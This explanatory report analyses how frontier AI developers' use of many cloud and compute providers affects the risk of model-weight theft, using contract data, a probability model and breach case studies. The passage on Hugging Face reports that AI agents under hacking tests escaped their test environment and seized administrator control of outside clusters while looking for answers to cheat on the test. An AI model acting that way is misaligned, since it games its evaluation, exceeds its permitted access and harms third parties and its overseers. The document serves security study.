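# Security and oversight when frontier AI developers use several cloud providers

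## How frontier developers came to use many compute providers

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Most of them rent the computers they use for training. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, once ran everything on Microsoft's cloud, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied on Amazon and Google. By late 2026, both had signed with many more compute providers, the companies that supply computing hardware for AI. These include hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft) and neoclouds (newer, smaller firms that specialize in AI chips). Using many providers affects how easily someone could steal a model, how well a developer copes with losing a supplier, and how much a government can learn about AI development from the companies that own the computers.

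### Weights, chips and ways to rent them

A trained model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its output. Inference is the later work of running the finished model to answer requests. Thieves would want the weights because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill one terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

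Training and inference both run on accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic. The main families are Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026), AMD's Helios rack has 72 GPUs and 31 terabytes of fast memory, and performs up to 1.4 × 10^18 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second. One rack could hold about thirty copies of the illustrative model. But suppose a training run needs 10^26 FLOP and the chips reach 40 percent of their top speed (both figures are illustrative). One rack would take more than five and a half years, and a hundred racks wired together would take about three weeks. So a developer can serve a model from a small part of almost any provider's data center, but to train one it wants a big cluster with very fast links between the chips.

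Developers get this hardware under arrangements that differ mainly in who runs the machines. In a managed cloud service, the provider owns the building and the chips and runs the software that starts jobs, stores files and controls access. In a bare-metal cluster, the provider keeps the machines powered, cooled and connected, and the developer installs its own software from the operating system up. In a leased data center, the developer rents a whole site, or the chips inside it, and a partner operates the site. A developer can also own the data center and employ its staff, which gives it the most control but ties up the most money.

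### From one cloud to many

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In January 2025, when OpenAI announced its Stargate data center venture, a right of first refusal on new capacity replaced Microsoft's exclusivity. OpenAI then signed with the neocloud CoreWeave and with Oracle. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal as part of a restructuring in which OpenAI committed to buy an additional $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Within days, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race*, put OpenAI's total at $750 billion by September 2026.

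Anthropic never had a single host in quite the same way. It named Google its preferred cloud provider in early 2023 and Amazon its primary one later that year, and both companies invested in it. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud in November 2025 and made large new agreements with Google, Amazon and the chip designer Broadcom in April 2026. SpaceX, which owns the rival AI developer xAI, became a supplier in May, and AMD became one in July.

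Frontier developers came to use many compute providers mostly because compute was scarce. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that customer demand exceeded its compute and that it had underestimated its needs in the past. According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company's compute spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, while OpenAI's has been growing about threefold a year. A company growing that fast buys from whoever can deliver. Anthropic also wanted to depend less on any one supplier, but its contracts do not appear to follow a security plan.

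### What Anthropic has signed

The best evidence on any developer's suppliers is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a public share offering. Anthropic filed it on October 26 and amended it on November 2 and November 10.

Anthropic's contracts with the three hyperscalers set minimum payments that it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists the amounts given in the first amendment to the IPO filing: $121.3 billion to Google through July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon through April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft through June 2033. The original filing, a week earlier, had put the Google figure at about $114.5 billion (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* reports that the Amazon agreement covers up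 to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity and the Google and Broadcom agreement about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs.

Anthropic also rents computing capacity from SpaceX, which is itself a frontier developer. Their first contract, reported in May in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), cost $1.25 billion a month. By October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's Nvidia chips. Zinner expects payments to reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Either company can end the agreements early, so the total may be lower. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes training the company's Grok 5 model at Colossus II while renting Anthropic capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II, so the two developers' work now shares a complex.

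Press totals for all of Anthropic's contracts range from about $500 billion to $900 billion, mostly because they count different things. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* appeared in September, before the filing was public. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill*, worked from a draft of the prospectus, and the total included up to $150 billion still under negotiation. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added $417 billion of commitments to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of obligations. Forlini also dates the $417 billion to December 31, 2025, which cannot be right because, in Global Data Center Hub's reading of the same filing, Anthropic had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2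 billion of leases that had not yet started on that day.

Anthropic left the total for its compute commitments blank in its first filing, then gave it in amendments as $895.4 billion on November 2 and $900.9 billion on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion is conditional or can be terminated, according to Cape Fear Advisors' count from the filing in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). Some of that amount depends on suppliers that have not yet found financing or a building. Anthropic expects to incur only about half of the $900.9 billion before the end of 2030.

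Much of the hardware doesn't exist yet. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint*, gives a path from 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 to 5 in 2026 and over 15 in 2028. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) could find specific sites for only 5.9 to 9.6 of the 15 gigawatts that Anthropic had contracted by October. At least a third of the contracted capacity therefore can't be traced to a site from public records.

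Anthropic needs software that can run its models on very different chips. Code tuned for a TPU will not run unchanged on an Nvidia GPU or a Trainium, so a developer has to adapt its programs to each chip family and check that the results agree. Forlini describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that assigns jobs to chips and providers, across Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs. Anthropic says this layer took years to build. The first racks of the large AMD deployment are due in the first half of 2027.

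### Anthropic Direct and the smaller suppliers

Anthropic Direct is Anthropic's plan to rely less on cloud providers that compete with it. Partners find the land, power and buildings, and run the sites. Anthropic leases the chips and is the only user of the facilities. It commits to the building first and to most of the chips later, when it has a better idea of what it needs. Global Data Center Hub reports that the first such site opened in 2026 and that the filing lists Fluidstack, a neocloud, as a provider of development and operations. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest.

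The owner of the chips, the owner of the building and the operator of one of these sites may be three different companies. Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom also backs $42 billion of notes that pay the chip rent. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a planned financing in which a company created for the purpose would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, for data centers reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. A rule addressed to "the compute provider" would have to specify which company it means.

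Anthropic has also signed with firms that few people would have called AI suppliers a year or two ago. Akamai, which is known for speeding up web page delivery, won a seven-year contract worth $11.6 billion. *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership* (Kelly, 2026) links the deal to demand for ordinary processors (CPUs) rather than accelerators. This matters for security because CPUs do the work around a model, such as running the code that an AI agent writes, and a CPU supplier does not have to hold the model's weights. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a six-year contract with Volta, which had only just launched and so had almost no operating record to examine.

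The entries below show the main supply relationships as of late 2026. The OpenAI entries are headline values from company announcements, which are less precise than the terms in a securities filing.

| Developer | Supplier | Value or capacity | Chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | at least $121.3 billion to 2033 | TPU | Sean |
| Anthropic | Amazon | at least $110.0 billion to 2036; up to 5 GW | Trainium | Sean; InterCapital |
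| Anthropic | Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion to 2033 | Nvidia GPU | Sean |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | Nvidia GPU | Zinner |
| Anthropic | Anthropic Direct partners | $125.2 billion of rent over five years | TPU in the Broadcom leases | Forlini |
| Anthropic | Nscale and Lambda (neoclouds) | up to $86 billion (draft filing) | not stated | Parekh |
| Anthropic | AMD (sells chips) | up to 2 GW from 2027 | AMD GPU | SiliconANGLE |
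| Anthropic | Akamai | $11.6 billion over seven years | CPU | Kelly |
| Anthropic | Volta | $10 billion over six years | not stated | Stanciuc |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | mainly Nvidia GPU | announced October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Oracle | over $300 billion; 4.5 GW | Nvidia GPU | announced 2025 |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $38 billion, then a further $100 billion | Nvidia GPU, Trainium | announced November 2025 and February 2026 |
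| OpenAI | CoreWeave | up to $22.4 billion | Nvidia GPU | announced 2025 |
| Google | mostly itself | no contract value | TPU | Google's own publications |
| SpaceX (xAI) | itself, at Colossus and Colossus II | no contract value | Nvidia GPU | Willison |
| Meta | largely itself; AMD sells it chips | up to 6 GW from AMD | AMD and Nvidia GPU | SiliconANGLE |

Google contrasts most clearly with these developers because it designs its own accelerators, builds its own data centers and trains its Gemini models there. Its own staff and security rules cover nearly the whole process, from chip design to training, so it does not have to vet a dozen outside hosts. But no independent supplier holds records of what Google trains, so a government that wants to know has to ask Google.

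### Three kinds of spreading

Developers can use compute providers in different ways, which a list of suppliers does not show. The most common and easiest is to serve copies of a finished model from many places. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude to their own cloud customers. Every site that serves the model independently needs a full set of weights, so more hosts mean more places from which the weights could be stolen.

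A developer can also run separate training jobs at different providers, such as a new base model at one and experiments on an older model at another. Each provider hosts a complete job and cannot see the others. Much of Anthropic's use of several providers is probably of this kind, though the published contracts don't specify which work goes where. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and under a third to serving customers.

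The hardest arrangement is a divided job, in which several providers each do part of the same training run and their clusters exchange results during training. Depending on the method, each provider may hold all of the model's weights or only some of them. Google has done something similar within the company. Its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models describes training the largest of them across several data centers joined by Google's own network. Dividing a run between companies means exchanging results over networks that no single firm controls.

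Separate training jobs on several clouds can look the same to the providers as one job divided among them. If, for example, three providers each record 10^26 FLOP of training for the same customer, the customer may have trained three models with 10^26 FLOP each or one model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. No provider could tell which from its own records.

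## How each added provider changes the chance that weights are stolen

Each new provider that trains or serves a model puts some or all of the weights within reach of more people and systems. The extra risk depends on how well that provider protects its copy and on how easily a thief could steal the weights without going through that provider.

### The path of a weight file

The weights first exist in the memory of the accelerators that train the model. The provider's technicians have physical access to these machines. In a managed cloud, its engineers also control the software, and even in a bare-metal cluster, the provider usually keeps a separate channel for restarting machines and updating their firmware. Network staff at both the provider and the developer maintain the links between the chips and the connection to the outside world.

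Training software regularly saves the current weights to storage in files called checkpoints, because a hardware failure could otherwise wipe out weeks of work. A long run leaves many checkpoints. The provider's storage administrators can reach the disks, but they can't read the files if the developer has encrypted them and keeps the keys elsewhere. Forgotten copies may be the bigger problem. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organization RAND (2024), lists less secure extra copies as a separate route to theft, including checkpoints left over from training and copies that a researcher meant to keep only for a while. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on protecting AI from the most capable states, said in the talk *Security* that some weights even sat on researchers' laptops.

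Once the model is ready, the developer sends the finished file to every provider that will serve it. Encryption protects the file on the way, so the companies that carry the traffic see only scrambled data. The people who matter most here are the developer's own release engineers, who can order a copy, and whoever controls the keys. The receiving provider's systems then make local copies, often in several regions. (A region is a group of data centers that a cloud company runs in one area.)

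Each server that answers requests loads the weights from local storage into its accelerators. A hundred of the AMD racks described earlier could hold about three thousand copies of a one-terabyte model. The weights normally sit unencrypted in the accelerators' memory because the chips have to do arithmetic with them. Confidential computing hardware is the exception, since it keeps data encrypted or isolated during use. Without it, someone who controls the server's software, or who can open the machine and has enough time, has little left to do to get a usable copy.

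| Stage | Physical access | Administrative access | Network access | New with each provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Provider's technicians and guards | Developer's researchers; provider's engineers in a managed cloud | Network staff of both companies | Almost everyone on the provider's side |
| Checkpoint storage | Provider's technicians | Storage administrators; holders of the keys | Any system with permission to read the files | Storage staff and another set of permissions |
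| Transfer | Staff who maintain the lines | Developer's release engineers | Carriers, who see encrypted traffic | A destination, an account and keys |
| Inference fleet | Technicians at every site | Provider's fleet engineers; developer's deployment team | Customers, through the public interface | Fleet engineers and site staff |
| Accelerator memory | Anyone who can open the server | Whoever controls the server's software | Nobody directly | The same staff, now close to unencrypted weights |

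The developer's own staff have access at every stage, however many providers there are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sorts attacks on weights into six categories, some of which depend little on the number of providers. For example, a thief who takes over an employee's computer may be able to use it to attack any site. The number of providers matters more for physical attacks and attacks on cloud infrastructure, because each new provider brings its own buildings and control software.

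### The chance of at least one theft

A simple formula separates the risk that all sites share from the risk that each provider adds. Let q be the chance in a given year that a thief gets the weights through something common to every site, such as the developer's staff, code or keys. Let p_i be the chance that a thief gets them through provider i. If these routes are independent, the chance of at least one theft in the year is

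P = 1 − (1 − q) ∏(1 − p_i)

The symbol ∏ means to multiply the terms for all the providers. Each bracket is the chance that one route fails, so the product is the chance that every route fails. RAND offers some support for treating the routes separately. It found that different kinds of attack can often be independent paths to the weights, and that spending more on blocking one kind doesn't make up for a gap in another.

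All the numbers below are illustrative.

| Shared chance q | Providers | Yearly chance of theft P |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | one at 1% | 5.95% |
| 5% | five at 1% | 9.66% |
| 5% | four at 1%, one at 5% | 13.3% |
| 30% | one at 1% | 30.7% |
| 30% | five at 1% | 33.4% |
| 0.5% | one at 1% | 1.5% |
| 0.5% | five at 1% | 5.4% |

Adding a provider with chance p of theft raises the existing total P by (1 − P) × p, which is nearly p when P is small. The hosts' risks therefore roughly add up, and the least secure host adds the most. In the 13.3 percent case, dropping the host at 5 percent would lower the total to 8.7 percent, while dropping one of the good hosts would lower it only to 12.4 percent. A developer would reduce its risk much more by fixing or leaving its worst host than by dropping a good one.

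*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) starts from a similar claim, that a company's weight security is at most as good as that of its compute providers. (The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules.) This is consistent with the formula, since P can't be lower than the largest p_i. But P is also higher than the risk at the worst host alone, because all the other routes add to it.

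The hosts probably differ in how well they can protect weights. In *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, the Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, warned that newer AI clouds may lack the hyperscalers' mature security operations, and that scarce compute may lead customers to put speed ahead of security. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's second risk assessment, Anthropic thinks weights are getting harder to protect partly because new compute is coming from providers of uneven security maturity.

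The relative increase in risk from adding providers depends heavily on q. Going from one provider to five multiplies the risk by about 1.1 if q is 30 percent, by 1.6 if q is 5 percent and by 3.6 if q is 0.5 percent. The absolute increase varies much less, at 2.7, 3.7 and 3.9 percentage points respectively. So two people who agree about how secure the hosts are could still disagree about whether extra hosts matter, because one of them thinks it is easy to steal the weights from the developer itself.

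In 2025 q was probably not small. RAND grades weight protection from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop the top operations of the most capable states. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, the level meant to stop organized criminals and insiders. Developers have good reason to lower q first, since each improvement protects every site. Several of the ten controls that Anthropic describes work this way, including hardware security keys for staff and a rule that a second employee must approve access to weights. Others, such as limits on how fast data can leave a sensitive environment, must be set up again on each provider's systems. As a developer lowers q, its hosts account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

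Both q and p also depend on the attacker. The most capable states may already be able to steal the weights through the developer. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from these states, and Anthropic's protections don't cover them. Amateurs would probably fail everywhere. Extra providers matter most for attackers in between, such as a skilled criminal group that can't break into the developer but might be able to break into a less secure provider.

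We cannot estimate these probabilities directly from past thefts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Suppose five developers each went three years without a theft. That would happen 40 percent of the time if the yearly risk were 5.95 percent, and 22 percent of the time if it were 9.66 percent. Such a record would be weak evidence for the lower figure, and it assumes that victims notice thefts. RAND points out that the most advanced attackers often go undiscovered for years.

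The few estimates of p are guesses. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6 percent that, within a year, Microsoft, Google or Amazon would decide that trying to take a competitor's weights from its own machines was worth the risk. An Anthropic employee replied that these companies' executives were unlikely to support such an attempt.

### Flaws that several hosts share

The formula assumes that a break-in at one host is unrelated to a break-in at another, but the hosts share a lot of software. The Atlantic Council notes that cloud services built independently can have similar flaws because they rely on the same open-source code or copy the same designs. In July 2025, for example, the security company Wiz reported a flaw in an Nvidia toolkit for running programs in isolated compartments. The flaw affected customers whichever cloud they used. No organization systematically checks whether a flaw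 found at one cloud also exists at the others.

RAND distinguishes flaws in a particular target from flaws in very widely used software. Widespread flaws are harder to find and more valuable, so state agencies and other large groups invest heavily in finding them and then use them in many operations. An attacker who already has one can try it on another host with little extra effort.

Overlap of this kind lowers P. With five hosts at 1 percent each and q at 5 percent, P is 9.66 percent if the hosts are fully independent. If they are always breached together, P is 5.95 percent, the same as with one host. In a more realistic case, there is a 10 percent chance each year that a dangerous flaw turns up in software all five use, and each host then independently has a 10 percent chance of losing the weights because it is slow to fix the flaw. Each host's yearly risk is still 1 percent. If the flaw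 turns up, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of the five is too slow, so P is 8.9 percent. Sharing software therefore removes less than a quarter of the extra risk from having five hosts, because a thief can steal the weights from any host that is slow to fix the flaw.

Attackers also choose their targets, which the formula leaves out. A group that can make only one serious attempt and knows which host is weakest will attack that host. P then depends only on q and the worst host, so adding a host raises P only if the new host is weaker than all the others. P stays at 5.95 percent for any number of hosts at 1 percent, but rises to 9.75 percent when one host at 5 percent is added.

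### Adding a region and adding a company

The number of cloud providers may be a poor measure of how widely the weights are spread, because one provider can hold copies in dozens of places. Habryka inferred from Claude's availability in many Amazon and Google cloud regions that the weights were in a large number of those companies' data centers. The announcement that Microsoft would offer Claude suggested that the weights would soon be in many of Microsoft's data centers too. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, because a provider can offer a model in one region and send the requests to another. A list of regions may therefore overstate the number of places that hold a copy.

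A new region of an existing provider brings new guards, technicians and buildings. It usually keeps the same login system, control software, security team and management. A new company brings all of these at once, along with its contractors and suppliers. The difference is easier to see if each provider's risk has two parts. Let c be the yearly chance of theft through something company-wide, such as the control software, and let r be the chance through any one region. A provider with m regions then has

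p = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − r)^m

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 0.8 percent and r is 0.01 percent. A provider with twenty regions then has a risk of about 1 percent. Adding a twenty-first region would raise the total risk by about 0.01 percentage points, while adding a second company with one region would raise it by about 0.8. If r were 0.1 percent, regions would matter much more. Going from one region to twenty would raise a provider's risk from 0.9 percent to 2.8 percent, about the same increase as adding two more companies with one region each.

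Most remote attacks fit the case in which c dominates. The Atlantic Council writes that a data center's physical location "does not determine its vulnerability" to badly configured access controls or unpatched software. Attacks that need someone in the building fit the other case better. In October 2026, Anthropic added security goals for the physical protection of data centers and said this protection matters more as its own data centers and bare-metal deployments grow.

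Habryka's main scenario belongs under c, although it looks like a physical attack. An executive at a cloud company orders a team to take the weights, and the team opens a server or alters the access logs. The executive could pick any of the company's sites, so once the company holds one copy, storing the weights in more of its regions adds little risk. An Anthropic security executive replied that Anthropic applies the same protection standard in all its deployment environments, including clouds, but gave no details about particular partners. Risk may still differ between hosts, since they may meet that standard with different staff and equipment.

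A single company can run very different environments. Anthropic serves its commercial models through Amazon's ordinary cloud, and serves Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Amazon's separate Secret and Top Secret clouds. Claude Gov users need a security clearance and must work from an accredited network. Counting Amazon as one provider would hide this difference. At some of Anthropic's leased sites, by contrast, several companies share responsibility for one building. Counting groups of sites that share administrators, software and keys is therefore better than counting companies. A region with its own administrators is then nearly a new provider, and two cloud companies that rent space in the same building share some of their risk.

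### Training clusters and inference copies

Most places that hold a copy of the weights use it for inference. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in accelerator memory, describes inference as spread over rented chips, shared data centers and many locations. The copies stay unchanged through millions of requests, so a thief has a long time to work on the same file. Training happens in fewer places, but a theft there can do the developer more harm.

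A training cluster may hold unreleased models, along with the code and methods for making the next ones. Thiergart argued that these methods are even harder to protect than weights, because a valuable idea can fit in a few lines of code. Limits on outgoing data do little to protect something that small. At an illustrative cap of 10 megabits per second, a one-terabyte weight file would take more than nine days to copy out, which gives the security team time to notice. A one-megabyte file of code would take less than a second.

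Inference and research sites also need different access to the weights. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require free access to the whole weight file, so a developer can limit access to a narrow interface. This works well for inference servers, which do one fixed job. Research clusters are harder to secure because researchers constantly change the code and often need to inspect the model's internals. Since research and development takes up most of Anthropic's compute spending, many of its new suppliers may hold more than copies of released models.

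An inference copy can be more sensitive than the public product, though. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, only by invitation, while Claude Fable 5 is generally available. According to ai.rud.is, the two have identical weights and differ in the filters around them. Someone who stole the weights from any host that serves Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5, without the filters.

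Some proposals would therefore restrict both training and inference to a few sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in the data center where it was trained and perhaps a few others. The main reason it gives is that inspectors can't monitor how people use a model unless they know about every copy. A frontier developer that serves its models through three hyperscalers could hardly follow this suggestion today.

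### When a new host lowers the risk

Adding a well-secured host can make theft less likely if it replaces a less secure one and the old host's copy of the weights is removed entirely. If the illustrative developer with four hosts at 1 percent and one at 5 percent signs with another host at 1 percent and removes the weights from the worst one, P falls from 13.3 to 9.66 percent. If it moves only some of the traffic and leaves the weights on the old host, P rises to 14.2 percent.

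Developers can't easily replace one cloud provider with another when compute is scarce. Anthropic's minimum payments to its three hyperscalers run into the 2030s, so it has little reason to leave any of them, and most of its new contracts add capacity. A developer can still choose new hosts carefully. Having several suppliers may help, because the developer can turn down an offer with poor security more easily than a company with only one supplier can.

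A developer can also get part of the benefit by keeping its strongest and unreleased models at its best-protected hosts and sending older or smaller ones elsewhere. CPU suppliers such as Akamai may need no weights. In the formula, P for the strongest model would then include only the hosts that hold it. In February 2026 Anthropic was not separating its main commercial models this way. It served both Opus 4.6, which needed the company's stronger protections, and Haiku 4.5, which did not, through the same three clouds and its own direct service.

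Better hardware could lower p at many hosts at once. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field should work on. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for holding weights ranked eighth. If hosts of every kind adopted such hardware, the number of providers would matter less.

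Using more providers may also change q. Each new provider adds deployment code, accounts and keys, and Thiergart's rule of thumb is that a more complex system gives attackers more places to attack. If going from one provider to five raised q from 5 to 7 percent, P would be 11.6 percent instead of 9.66. But q could also fall if working with many clouds led a developer to build one strict system of its own for keys and approvals. RAND advises keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of systems with access controls and monitoring, and calls this a prerequisite for many other protections. A developer with a dozen providers can still control and monitor access, but it has to keep track of copies on systems that it mostly doesn't own.

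## What breaches of cloud providers show about the risk

Published reports of breaches show how far one mistake can let an intruder get and how long it takes anyone to notice, but they don't provide the missing probabilities.

### Microsoft's stolen key

In 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government used a stolen signing key to read email on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. Such a key approves the digital passes that let people into their accounts, so anyone with the key can forge them. The intrusion affected 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government and industry panel that studied major incidents. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

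Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But its staff replaced these keys by hand, and they stopped doing so in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw meant it also worked for business and government accounts, which gave the group access to almost any mailbox on the service. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key, but still didn't know by the end of the review.

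This kind of failure is a company-wide risk for a provider, since one key worked everywhere, regardless of the number of data centers. However, weights may be harder to steal this way than email, because a host can store encrypted weights without holding the keys, while a mail service has to open messages for its users. Weights are also much larger. If each email were 100 kilobytes (an illustrative figure), 60,000 emails would total 6 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of the size of a one-terabyte model.

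### Two intrusions at Fireworks AI

The breaches at Fireworks AI, a startup that runs and customizes models for more than 10,000 customers, are the closest case to a theft of weights from a compute provider. In early October 2026, intruders used the company's internal credentials to enter customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that, for a limited set of accounts, this breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", where secrets are the passwords and keys that programs use. On October 23, criminals attacked an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they went through that company to Fireworks' development machines and ran a job of their own, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.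 Customers who had vetted Fireworks would not necessarily have vetted the cloud company that hosted its machines.

The incomplete models were a few customers' unfinished weights, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese summary of Fireworks' November 9 notice. Intruders therefore reached customers' weights at a host, though access doesn't prove that they made a usable copy. The press reports don't name the owners. In its first notice, a month earlier, Fireworks had reported no sign of access to model data. That notice would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on it when deciding whether to remove its weights.

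The intruders also got into customers' own systems, because Fireworks held keys to them. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, describes how someone used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's license data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, without setting off Uber's alerts. Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*, reported in mid-November that nearly 7,900 people had been affected so far, according to state filings. At the coding company Cursor, a key issued to Fireworks gave access to stored records from coding agents. Those records contained more credentials, which led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace. Notion lost chat transcripts from fewer than 1 percent of its customer workspaces, according to Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.

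A weak host could therefore endanger more than its own copy of a frontier developer's weights. If the host holds credentials for the developer's systems, a break-in at the host could also raise the risk shared by every site. The developer can limit this by giving each host only narrow permissions and being ready to revoke them quickly.

Yang links the intrusions to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to hosted models and resell it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for the stolen credentials and victims with fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Such criminals want to use a model rather than own a copy, so the attackers probably weren't looking for weights, but they came across some at Fireworks.

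### Weak barriers between customers

Many compute providers put several customers on the same machines or networks and rely on software to keep those customers apart. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates AI clouds, tested how well this works on 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026, using the access that an ordinary customer would have (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*).

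The testers could often see information about other customers, who included banks, AI labs and a national intelligence agency. One provider's monitoring dashboard used a single access token that could read every customer's logs. Another provider's cluster ran software that was more than two years out of date. The testers found a way to take control of other customers' systems there, and demonstrated it on a second account of their own. Another customer there sold access to open models, so its users' data was exposed too.

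The testers used only known flaws and badly chosen settings. Several providers had still not fixed the flaw in Nvidia's toolkit that Wiz reported in 2025, although Nvidia had released a patch. The testers used this flaw to escape from their isolated compartments, but they were still inside a virtual machine, a second barrier they did not try to break.

These findings apply only partly to frontier developers, who usually rent bare-metal clusters, insist on strict access rules and let the operator see their systems but not change them. They don't share servers with other customers, but they may still share a network with them. Many of these servers contain a network card that is itself a small computer. If a provider wipes the server between customers but not the card, tampering could remain in place when the next customer uses the server. A model served from machines shared with other customers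 would be more exposed.

### AI agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where companies store and share models. OpenAI says the agents were looking for answers that would let them cheat on the test. According to Nanos and colleagues' timeline, they gained administrator control of several Hugging Face computer clusters within about two days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. With that much control, an intruder seeking private model weights might well have been able to get them.

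The agents also got into code running at Modal Labs, a cloud provider for AI work. Modal's chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that the security gap was in a customer's code, not in Modal's platform. A count of breaches "at cloud providers" could reasonably include or exclude such a case.

### Unreleased models

None of these 2026 incidents involved a confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights. Outsiders did use unreleased or restricted models, but they did not gain access by breaking into a compute provider.

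The most serious case involved Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a handful of people in a private chat group got access on the day Anthropic announced the model. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group found the model by combining this person's credentials with details from a breach at Mercor, an AI training and recruiting startup. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that they guessed the model's web address.

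The group could send requests to Mythos but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off access and the group could not retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment. A source told Bloomberg that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, but this is unconfirmed.

Developers have also exposed their own information and models. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Anthropic left details of Mythos in a publicly accessible database and later exposed nearly 2,000 source code files for about three hours. OpenAI's coding tool Codex briefly offered some subscribers GPT-5.5 and other models before their release. Using fewer cloud providers would not have prevented any of these incidents. They suggest that the risk developers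 face regardless of how many providers they use was still considerable in 2026.

### How long intruders went unnoticed

| Incident | Time before discovery | Who noticed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Exchange Online, 2023 | At least a month | The State Department, a customer | Cyber Safety Review Board |
| Fireworks, first intrusion | No start date reported | Fireworks | Greig |
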